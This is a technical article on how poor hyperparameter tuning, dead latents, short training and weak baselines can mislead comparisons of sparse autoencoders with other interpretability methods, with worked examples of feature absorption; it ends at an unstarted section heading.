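# Under-tuned methods and weak baselines in comparisons of interpretability methods

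## How a comparison can mislead about a method

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a neural network to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. The field has few agreed ways of checking its methods, so researchers often run two methods on the same task and report which one scored higher. The result depends on how each method was implemented and which settings were used. A method can lose because it cannot do the task, or because someone chose a poor learning rate, applied it at the wrong layer or stopped its training too early. It can also win because its rivals were set up badly in these ways.

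Most of the disputed cases concern one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and following them takes some background on what an SAE is for.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, which is a list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these studies, there are 26 layers and the main vector has 2,304 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these vectors, such as "this text is in French". A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things rather than representing one feature.

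*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard explanation. On this account, features correspond to directions in activation space, and a model can hold more features than it has dimensions if it lets the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features rarely occur together and interference stays low.

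Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions, and a ReLU at the output, which turns negative numbers into zero, filtered out the small amounts of interference. They said it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so any method for finding them produces estimates that are hard to check.

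### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition holds, an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of a few feature directions out of a very large set. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to learn that set. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

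Each entry $z_j$ is a latent, and $d_j$ is the direction that the latent contributes when it is active. The set of all the directions is the dictionary. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionary is 32 times as long as the activation vector, which gives 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The usual training objective has two terms:

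$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \right].$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the summed sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token; Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 between 80 and 320. Nothing in the loss measures whether latents match concepts. Researchers hope that directions which rebuild the activations a few at a time will be the model's own features, but whether they are is in question. Researchers therefore tend to call the unit of the dictionary a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept it may or may not capture.

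SAE designs differ mostly in $\sigma$, the function that decides which latents stay on:

- ReLU zeroes negative values and leaves the sparsity to the penalty, which has the side effect of shrinking the latents that do fire.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, so the researcher sets L0 directly.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so that $k$ holds on average and individual tokens can use more or fewer.
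- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it.

### Probes, steering and testbeds

One of the two tasks that recur in the comparisons is detecting a concept. For this, a researcher trains a probe, which is a simple and usually linear classifier, on activations from labelled examples ("French" or "not French"). Researchers can compare a probe fitted to the raw activation vector with one fitted to the latents of an SAE. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

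The other task is steering: changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the common recipe for SAEs. Run the encoder, fix one latent $f$ at a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever part of $x$ the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Almost everything cancels, and the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f,$$

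a push along a single direction, with $\alpha$ as the steering strength. Steering doesn't require an SAE. Older methods such as ActAdd and CAA, in the summary given by *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), take the push from the difference between activations on contrasting inputs.

A testbed is a model or dataset built or chosen so that the right answer is known in advance. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were an early example. Transformers trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games are another. The moves determine the state of the board, so a researcher can check how much of that state a dictionary recovers.

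### Ceiling and shortfall

Take a method $M$, a task, and a set of settings that the method's users may choose from. Each choice gives some score. The ceiling $C_M$ is the best score over all permitted settings. The tuning shortfall $T_M$ is the distance between that ceiling and the score from the settings somebody actually used, so it is never negative. The observed score is then

$$S_M = C_M - T_M,$$

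and the observed gap between methods A and B is

$$S_A - S_B = (C_A - C_B) - (T_A - T_B).$$

Readers of a comparison usually want $C_A - C_B$. What they get has the difference in shortfalls mixed in. Suppose two methods detect some concept with these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| | Ceiling | Tuning shortfall | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Method B | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

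A is the better method by 0.06, but its shortfall is 0.10 larger, so it loses by 0.04. A paper that printed only the last column would recommend B. Rearranging the formula gives a rough test for any published result: the winner has the higher ceiling only if the loser's extra shortfall is smaller than the winning margin. Slight under-tuning of the loser could therefore explain a lead of 0.04, while a lead of 0.40 would require much more.

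If poor tuning lowers both methods' scores by the same amount, a comparison still ranks them correctly. Using the same settings for both doesn't guarantee this, because a learning rate that suits one design may suit another less well. Korznikov and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same learning rate, data order and initialisation for fairness. This is a sensible control, but it could still leave some SAEs further below their best performance than others.

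There is an awkwardness in all this, which is that nobody observes a ceiling. The best score found so far is only a lower bound on it. A re-run with better settings can therefore refute the claim that a method is incapable of something, while a long search that fails makes the claim more likely without proving it. (Even the lower bound takes some care. The highest of many noisy scores tends to flatter the method, and for this reason Jørgensen and Hansen picked each steering strength on one part of their generated responses and reported the score on another.)

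An intrinsic limit is a failure that no choice of settings removes. Establishing one generally takes an argument about the method itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which a single dimension carries two sparse features. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however much training data it has and however good the optimiser is.

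These definitions depend on what counts as "permitted", and some disputes are about that. SAEs are attractive partly because they learn their dictionary without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled text to choose which latents to steer with, and the SAEs scored better. One can describe this as removing a shortfall or as switching to another method with a higher ceiling. Neither description is wrong, but comparing these SAEs with a baseline that had no access to the same labels is no longer fair.

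### Two errors

Under-tuning a method can make it look like a failure, and under-tuning the baseline, the simpler or established method it is compared with, can make the new method look better than it is. People who propose a method tend to under-tune the baseline, because they have usually spent months getting their own method to work and less time on its rivals. People who test somebody else's method may under-tune it because they never learnt its quirks.

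Published comparisons of transcoders and SAEs could contain either error. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of one model component from that component's input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Shi and colleagues compare two reports. Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2-small and two Pythia models. The team behind Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged that they had tuned the training recipe for their own method, and the Gemma Scope team listed tuning as a possible explanation for the disagreement. The two reports also used different models, so both rankings may be right for the models tested.

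A method can be under-tuned without anyone being careless, as a second case from the same survey shows. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test than SAEs trained on text from one narrow task, and they attributed the difference to how well the training text matched the task. But the general SAEs took more compute to train, so they got a narrower search over hyperparameters (the settings chosen before or around training). Shi and colleagues regard the comparison as partly confounded for that reason.

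A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives an example from classification, where the apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank once the baseline used a stronger way of pooling the raw activations.

### Where a shortfall enters

The most obvious way to under-tune a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to train it badly. The dictionary's width, its L0, the learning rate and the amount of data all matter, and a bad run can leave some latents dead, so that they never activate. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment with 128 true features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. Anyone who had tried only $k = 50$ might have concluded that TopK does not work.

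Even with a well-trained SAE, the user must pick a latent from tens of thousands. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the rule for choosing latents. Average steering scores rose on all three models tested, with the largest relative gain on the smallest, Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAEs stayed the same, they can't have caused the part of the earlier deficit that the new rule removed.

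Comparing methods at different layers can also mislead. On CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering a model into a chosen output language, a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the winning entry used layer 20 and the SAE entry used layer 25, and that the two pipelines differed in which layers were available and how the settings were selected. They conclude that one whole pipeline outperformed the other, but they don't attribute the gap to the SAE itself. That seems right, though these differences would need to have a very large effect to explain the entire 42-point gap.

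The choice of steering strength can also mislead a comparison, because steering fails when it is too weak to have an effect or so strong that it ruins the text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ran a grid search over how the strength was scaled, how the model sampled words, and whether the intervention applied throughout or only during generation. Scaling the strength to the typical size of the activations gave the best average rating from the language model judge, but a fixed strength often gave a larger share of high-rated samples. The best setting therefore depended on which of these two reasonable measures one used.

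Implementation details can also distort a comparison, though abstracts rarely mention them. Lamsiyah and colleagues give two examples. If a steering script doesn't add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, the measured effect includes damage to the model as well as the effect of the edit. The way an SAE normalises its directions also changes the scale of its latents, so a steering strength of 5 in one SAE may not equal a strength of 5 in another.

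Most of the other problems stem from limited compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to train each SAE. At that rate, trying five sparsity levels for one design at one layer takes about 60 GPU-hours. Tuning the learning rate or repeating runs with other random seeds would take more.

Better choices would reduce all of these shortfalls, but they can't fix a defect in the test. The ceiling and the shortfall are both measured in units of the score, so if the score doesn't track what it is meant to measure, even perfect tuning of every method won't make the comparison valid. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of SAEBench, a widely used suite of SAE metrics, that included an artificial dictionary made of 4,096 true directions with exactly correct activations. On one metric, this ideal dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 ordinary trained ones. Korznikov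 and colleagues tested SAEs whose directions were partly frozen at random values and found that they scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard measures.

The model may also not represent the concept at all, in which case every method for finding it will fail, but not because of a flaw in the method.

### Why sparse autoencoders supply most of the cases

An SAE has an unusual number of settings to get wrong. A linear probe requires choosing perhaps a layer and a regularisation strength, while an SAE also requires choosing the width, sparsity, activation function, training data, latent and, for steering, the strength. Many of these choices interact. Training takes so much compute that few groups can search the settings properly. The Gemma Scope release, with more than 400 SAEs, used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Most researchers use released SAEs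 with the settings their makers chose.

Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. SAEs became a leading hope for reading a model's concepts without having to name them first. Then in 2025 several teams reported that simpler methods did better at steering and probing, which cast doubt on much of the earlier investment and gave its defenders good reason to check the settings. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal. With different latents and a separate strength for each, SAEs steered much better than the 2025 result had suggested, but still not as well as a plain written prompt.

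## Training faults that can pass for limits

An SAE with 65,536 latents may use far fewer, because training can leave many of them dead. Training may also stop before the remaining latents have converged. Either fault changes the SAE's scores, and readers can't detect it from a results table that lists only width and L0.

### How a latent dies

Each latent $j$ has a row of encoder weights $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$, and its pre-activation on an input $x$ is $p_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. In a ReLU SAE the latent fires when $p_j$ is above zero. With the usual training loss, a single example gives these gradients for the latent's encoder weights and for its dictionary direction:

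$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \mathbf{1}[p_j > 0]\,\big(\lambda - 2\, d_j \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2\, z_j\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[p_j > 0]$ equals 1 when the latent fires and 0 otherwise. While the latent fires, the penalty $\lambda$ pushes its pre-activation down, and the reconstruction term pushes it up if $d_j$ points towards the part of $x$ that the SAE has not reconstructed. If the penalty outweighs the latent's contribution to reconstruction, the latent gets weaker with each step. Once many small steps or a single overlarge one have pushed $p_j$ below zero on every training input, both gradients are exactly zero, and further training gives the latent no push to fire again.

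TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but their latents can die too. A latent activates only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest for the token, so a latent that never ranks in the top $k$ receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

Researchers use different windows to count dead latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a window of 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. A short window can miss latents for rare concepts. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, some latents counted as dead did fire, but too rarely to be caught within the window. The shares of dead latents in two papers are therefore comparable only if the windows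 are similar.

### How researchers revive dead latents

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used resampling in 2023, which gives dead latents new weights partway through training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out one version as an algorithm:

1. List the $m$ latents that have not fired.
2. Draw $m$ activations at random and run the current SAE on them.
3. Compute the error $x - \hat{x}$ for each activation and scale it to length one.
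4. Give each dead latent one of these errors as its dictionary direction, the same vector times 0.1 as its encoder weights, and a bias of zero.

Each revived latent then points at something the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.

The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, works continuously instead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes it as training the dead latents to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the live ones. The training script selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, decodes them with the ordinary dictionary directions to get $\hat{e}$, and adds $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss. This gives the dead latents a gradient towards whatever the live ones are missing. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a typical recent recipe, with up to 256 dead latents at a time, a weight of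 1/32 on the extra term, and $e$ treated as a fixed target. If $e$ were not fixed, training could lower the extra loss by making the live latents leave an error that is easier to reconstruct.

This remedy can itself be faulty if the auxiliary step applies a ReLU. Many dead latents have negative pre-activations, which the ReLU sets to zero, so these latents contribute nothing and again get no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) fixed this with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through.

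Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, started training with the decoder set to the transpose of the encoder and found this important for avoiding dead latents. Each latent then initially writes in the direction it reads from, so it tends to reduce the reconstruction error as soon as it fires. They also raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps, which gives latents time to become useful before the full penalty applies.

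The auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Gemini. With 64 active latents per embedding, an average of 2,713 latents were dead without the auxiliary loss and 38 with it. With 128 active latents, the average fell from 1,296 to 184. These averages cover only three seeds, and the number of latents still dead with the loss varied a lot between seeds, but the drop is much bigger than that variation.

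By 2026 the auxiliary loss was close to standard. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) states that all the major public recipes known to its authors include it or an equivalent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma Scope had no separate auxiliary loss and relied on its initialisation, warm-up and other measures, so Gemma Scope fits that description only if those measures count as an equivalent.

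*SynthSAEBench* still reports dead latents at an L0 of 15 with the auxiliary loss on, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. The dictionary in these SAEs is nested, so the first group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. Adapting the auxiliary loss to this nesting left fewer latents dead and gave better SAEs. A training recipe that suits one design can therefore leave another under-tuned.

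### Reading the early counts

The best-known dead shares are from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their rounded percentages imply these live widths:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead share | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Plotting the usefulness of these SAEs against their nominal width would therefore underestimate the benefit of extra live latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues describe a rising share of dead latents as a general difficulty with larger SAEs.

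Templeton and colleagues expected better training to lower these shares, and for smaller dictionaries it has. The 65% figure comes from one training recipe at one date, so it is poor evidence about SAEs in general. However, the low counts from 2026 are for dictionaries of at most 65,536 latents, so they aren't directly comparable with that figure.

### What dead latents do to a comparison

*Size Doesn't Matter* shows how easily omitting a remedy for dead latents could have made a new encoder appear to beat the standard one. The paper proposes an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity, so that the size of the activation vector doesn't affect the score. In the main runs, which used an auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents, both encoders kept at least 99% of their latents alive, and their reconstruction differed by at most 0.4%. Without the auxiliary loss, after 50 million tokens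 on Gemma-2-2B, 54–69% of the standard encoder's latents were dead, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.1% of the new encoder's. The new encoder's explained variance was also 3.9 to 6.7% higher in these runs.

If the paper had reported only these later runs, cosine scoring would have looked like a clearly better way to reconstruct activations. The paper presents the runs as a stress test and bases its argument on a 14.6% gain in probing that remained with the auxiliary loss on, which dead latents can't explain.

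Improving the baselines doesn't always change which method wins. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compared a new method, BeFOND, with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, then tried to improve those three with changes that included resampling, a decaying learning rate and a different L0. The baselines then recovered features much better, but BeFOND stayed ahead on all three recovery scores, including the one for rare features. This makes weak baselines a less likely explanation for BeFOND's lead. Because several settings changed at once, the experiment can't show how much resampling contributed.

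### The SAEBench reversal

In the cases so far, dead latents hurt the SAE that has them, but they can also make it look better, as happened with SAEBench, the suite of SAE metrics first released by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (December 2024).

One of the metrics measures feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property such as "starts with S" fails to activate on some words because more specific latents activate instead. ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, showed relatively little absorption. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs showed much more, which the authors presented as an unintended consequence of the field's focus on better reconstruction. They also warned that their ReLU SAEs had many dead latents, which they meant to fix, and that the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope had trained for much longer, which by itself increases absorption.

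Version 1.0, in March 2025, used a newly trained set of SAEs and a different ReLU recipe. The old recipe followed Anthropic's 2023 paper, which keeps every dictionary direction at length one. The new one followed Anthropic's April 2024 update, which lets the lengths vary and penalises each latent's activation multiplied by the length of its direction. With the new recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design tested.

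Karvonen and colleagues believe that dead latents had caused the earlier result. This is plausible because absorption requires specific latents to do the absorbing, and a dictionary with many dead latents has fewer available. In their later results, absorption also got worse as dictionaries grew wider, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, so a wide dictionary with many dead latents should score like a narrower one. But they don't report what share of latents were dead when they explain the reversal, and they standardised other training settings at the same time, so their explanation remains a well-motivated guess. A fairly direct test would be to train narrow ReLU SAEs with the new recipe, each with as many latents as were alive in the old SAEs, and see whether absorption is as low as it was in the old ones.

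Whatever the exact cause, better training reversed the ranking, which had favored the poorly trained design. Someone choosing settings by the absorption score alone would have preferred the dictionary with more dead latents. Poor training therefore doesn't always lower the score that a comparison reports.

SAEBench's automated interpretability metric could also hide dead latents. It uses a language model to describe latents and then tests the descriptions, but it samples only latents that are not dead, so an SAE can score well even if most of its dictionary is dead.

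### How long training has to run

The SAEs in version 1.0 were trained on 500 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at earlier checkpoints, and found that many metrics made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. In the December version, metrics levelled off at very different points, and TopK needed fewer tokens than ReLU. A short training run therefore favours TopK, even if both designs train on the same number of tokens.

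Reproducibility, meaning that two SAEs differing only in their random seed learn the same directions, takes much longer. Liu measured this in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* by finding, for each direction in one dictionary, the most similar direction in the other, and averaging the cosine similarities. Unrelated dictionaries score above zero on this measure, because among thousands of random directions one will usually lie fairly close to any given direction. Liu therefore calculated this chance level and compared the results with it.

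The first experiment used a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when the dictionaries from two seeds were no more similar than random ones. For TopK SAEs, the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level. A researcher who stopped when the loss levelled off would have found no agreement between seeds and could have concluded that SAEs don't learn reproducible features.

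Liu also found a false limit of this kind in a language model, Pythia-410M. Stability seemed to depend on whether the ratio of dictionary size to the effective dimension of the activations crossed a threshold. With enough training, the threshold disappeared, and stability reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level at every dictionary size tested, from 1.3 to 10 times the effective dimension.

In the arithmetic model, by contrast, resampling raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure. Measuring consistency at epoch 10 would have given a higher score than the fully trained SAEs reached.

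### How much data is enough

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million level even with 5 million tokens, and very close with 25 million. Absorption was often lower with less data, which agrees with the warning in the first SAEBench post. Interpretability scores went up in some configurations and down in others.

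Probing accuracy also stayed near the reference in most cases. For one ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, accuracy with a single latent was 0.756 after 5 million tokens and 0.805 after 500 million. That difference of about five points is too small to explain a large lead but could reverse a close comparison.

The learned directions converged much more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent of a smaller run with one latent of the 500-million-token SAE, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary direction. A latent meets the loose criterion if both pairings give it the same partner, and the strict criterion if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

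| SAE | Training tokens | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Both studies find that reconstruction settles earlier in training than the latents' directions do. They seem to disagree about the early stage, where Liu found no more agreement than chance but Ghosh and colleagues matched at least two thirds of the latents. This is partly because Ghosh and colleagues' loose criterion accepts poor matches. One pair they print matches a latent for medical words with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

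The comparisons also differ. Liu compared SAEs with different seeds, while Ghosh and colleagues compared short runs with one long run that probably began from the same initial weights. In two of the three pairs of latents they print, both latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started independently. SAEs with the same starting point resemble each other before they have learnt much. The match rates therefore measure how far a short run has moved towards one particular long run, and a second long run with a new seed might agree less well with the first.

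Data alone may not explain these results, because the smaller runs may also have trained for fewer steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation once. These statements seem to conflict, since with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If the small runs did take fewer steps, the smallest ended before the 5,000-step warm-up of the sparsity setting was over, and too little training could account for some of the poor matching.

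Even enough training may not make all SAEs agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge as data grows, but they assume that a single set of directions minimises the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They find that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Several sets of directions may describe such a subspace about equally well, in which case more training wouldn't make SAEs converge on the same set.

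A different training recipe might improve agreement between seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and its dictionary direction at one. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained this way agreed better across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training, and the difference appeared early. Disagreement between seeds in a published study may therefore come from short training, the recipe or the objective itself, and a single training run isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

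### Checking a published failure

When a paper reports that SAEs failed at a task, its training appendix often shows whether a training fault is a likely explanation. The first things to check are the share of latents that are dead and the window used to count them. An SAE with 16,384 latents, 60% of them dead, has only about 6,500 working latents. If the paper doesn't report the share but the SAE is public, anyone with a GPU can count the latents that never activate over 10 million tokens.

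How many training tokens an SAE needs depends on the claim being tested. Fifty million may be enough to compare reconstruction, at least for dictionaries of moderate width, but it is too few to support the claim that no latent exists for a concept, or that SAEs trained with different seeds inevitably disagree.

A learning-rate schedule can be compared with the one in SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues raised the rate from zero to 0.0003 over the first 1,000 steps and lowered it back to zero over the last 20% of training. Templeton and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the compute budget grows, so a rate chosen in a small pilot may be too high for the full run. A checkpoint at 50 million tokens of a 500-million-token run has not yet had its final learning-rate decay, so it may do worse than an SAE whose whole schedule was planned for 50 million tokens.

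A loss curve that is still falling at the end of training suggests that the SAE needed more of it. A flat curve does not guarantee that training was long enough, because in Liu's small model the directions kept changing for a thousand epochs after the loss settled.

An SAE that may use more latents per token should reconstruct at least as well, so a dip in the plot of reconstruction against L0 also suggests that a run went wrong. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found such dips at some sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B and attributed them to difficulties in training. They had also made the baseline dictionaries 50% wider than those of their own method, to equalise training compute. This is generous to the baseline, but less so if many of the extra latents die.

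## Limits that follow from the method's objective

Better training can fix faults such as dead latents, but it can't help if the training loss is lowest at a wrong dictionary, because a better optimiser will then reach that dictionary more reliably. Where researchers know the right dictionary, they can tell these two situations apart by comparing its loss with that of the learned dictionary.

### The loss-comparison test

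To find out why an SAE did not learn the true dictionary, researchers can pair that dictionary with the best encoder the SAE's design allows and compare its training loss with the trained SAE's, using the same data and settings. If the true dictionary has the lower loss, the optimiser failed to find a better solution, which more training or another learning rate might find. If the learned dictionary has a lower or equal loss, the objective is at fault because it does not favour the true dictionary.

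If the true dictionary has a lower loss than the learned one, the optimiser has failed to find the minimum, but the objective may also be at fault. Some other wrong dictionary may have a lower loss than both, in which case even perfect optimisation would give a wrong result. Evidence against the objective is firmer, since a single wrong dictionary with a lower loss than the true one proves that the true dictionary is not the minimum. That conclusion holds only for the loss, settings and kind of data tested.

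Nobody has the true dictionary of a real language model, so we start with examples small enough to calculate, then look for the predicted effects in real SAEs.

### Feature absorption

The SAEBench reversal results from absorption, in which specific latents fire in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues traced absorption to the sparsity penalty in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

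Let A and B be two features with orthogonal unit directions. B occurs only with A, as "is the word *short*" occurs only with "starts with S". A occurs alone on 30% of inputs, A and B occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The true dictionary has one latent for A and one for B. The absorbing dictionary has a latent for A that switches off whenever B is present, and a latent for "A and B together" with direction $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$.

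| Input | Probability | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.3 | A at 1 | A at 1 |
| A with B | 0.1 | A at 1, B at 1 | "A and B" at $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Neither | 0.6 | none | none |
| **Expected L0** | | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Expected L1** | | 0.5 | 0.441 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is $0.5\lambda$ for the true dictionary and $0.441\lambda$ for the absorbing one. The absorbing dictionary therefore has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero only makes the two tie with each other and with countless other dictionaries. An ordinary encoder can produce the absorbing activations, with weights $A - B$ for one latent and $\sqrt{2}\,B$ for the other, so better optimisation makes the error more likely.

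Chanin and colleagues describe a continuous path between the two dictionaries, so training doesn't have to jump from one to the other. Along this path, the encoder weights are $A - \delta B$ and $B$, and the dictionary directions are $A$ and $B + \delta A$. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and with the probabilities above, the L1 is $0.5 - 0.1\delta$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. (It ends at 0.4 rather than 0.441 because they let the directions grow longer than one.) The proof covers only this family of weights, so it doesn't show that full absorption is the best of all solutions. In their toy experiment, though, an SAE with four latents recovered four features perfectly when they were independent, but learned the absorbing pattern when one feature occurred only with another.

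A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its limit on active latents can also favor absorption. With $k = 1$, the absorbing dictionary can fully reconstruct $A + B$ but the true one can't. With $k = 2$, the two do equally well in this example. Real activations nearly always contain more to reconstruct, so an SAE that doesn't need a separate latent for A can activate another latent instead.

In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction. That component evidently supplied the first-letter information that the "starts with S" latent would otherwise have supplied.

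They then looked for settings that avoid the problem, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and a smaller set of their own on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every SAE they tested showed absorption. It was worse in wider and in sparser dictionaries, as expected if extra latents can be used for special cases and a tighter sparsity limit favors using them. In less sparse SAEs, however, the first-letter latents fired on many wrong words. No SAE matched a linear probe at any sparsity. This is good evidence that changing width and L0 can't remove absorption, but these were only two of the settings, and nearly all the SAEs were trained with the usual kind of objective.

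Some faults of the objective do depend on the penalty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, that share a parent direction and each have a distinct part of size $\alpha$. Giving each concept its own latent costs $k\lambda$. Using one latent for the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so merging is cheaper once

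$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two concepts and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is $\lambda = 1$. Below it, separate latents give a lower value of the objective than merging does, so a researcher could avoid this error by choosing a smaller penalty. Zhang and colleagues also call this merging "absorption", but here the specific concepts disappear into the general one, whereas in the "short" example a specific latent replaces the general latent in some cases. Their theorem compares only two ways of coding. In trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the predicted crossover appeared in 12 of 16 configurations.

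### Changing the objective

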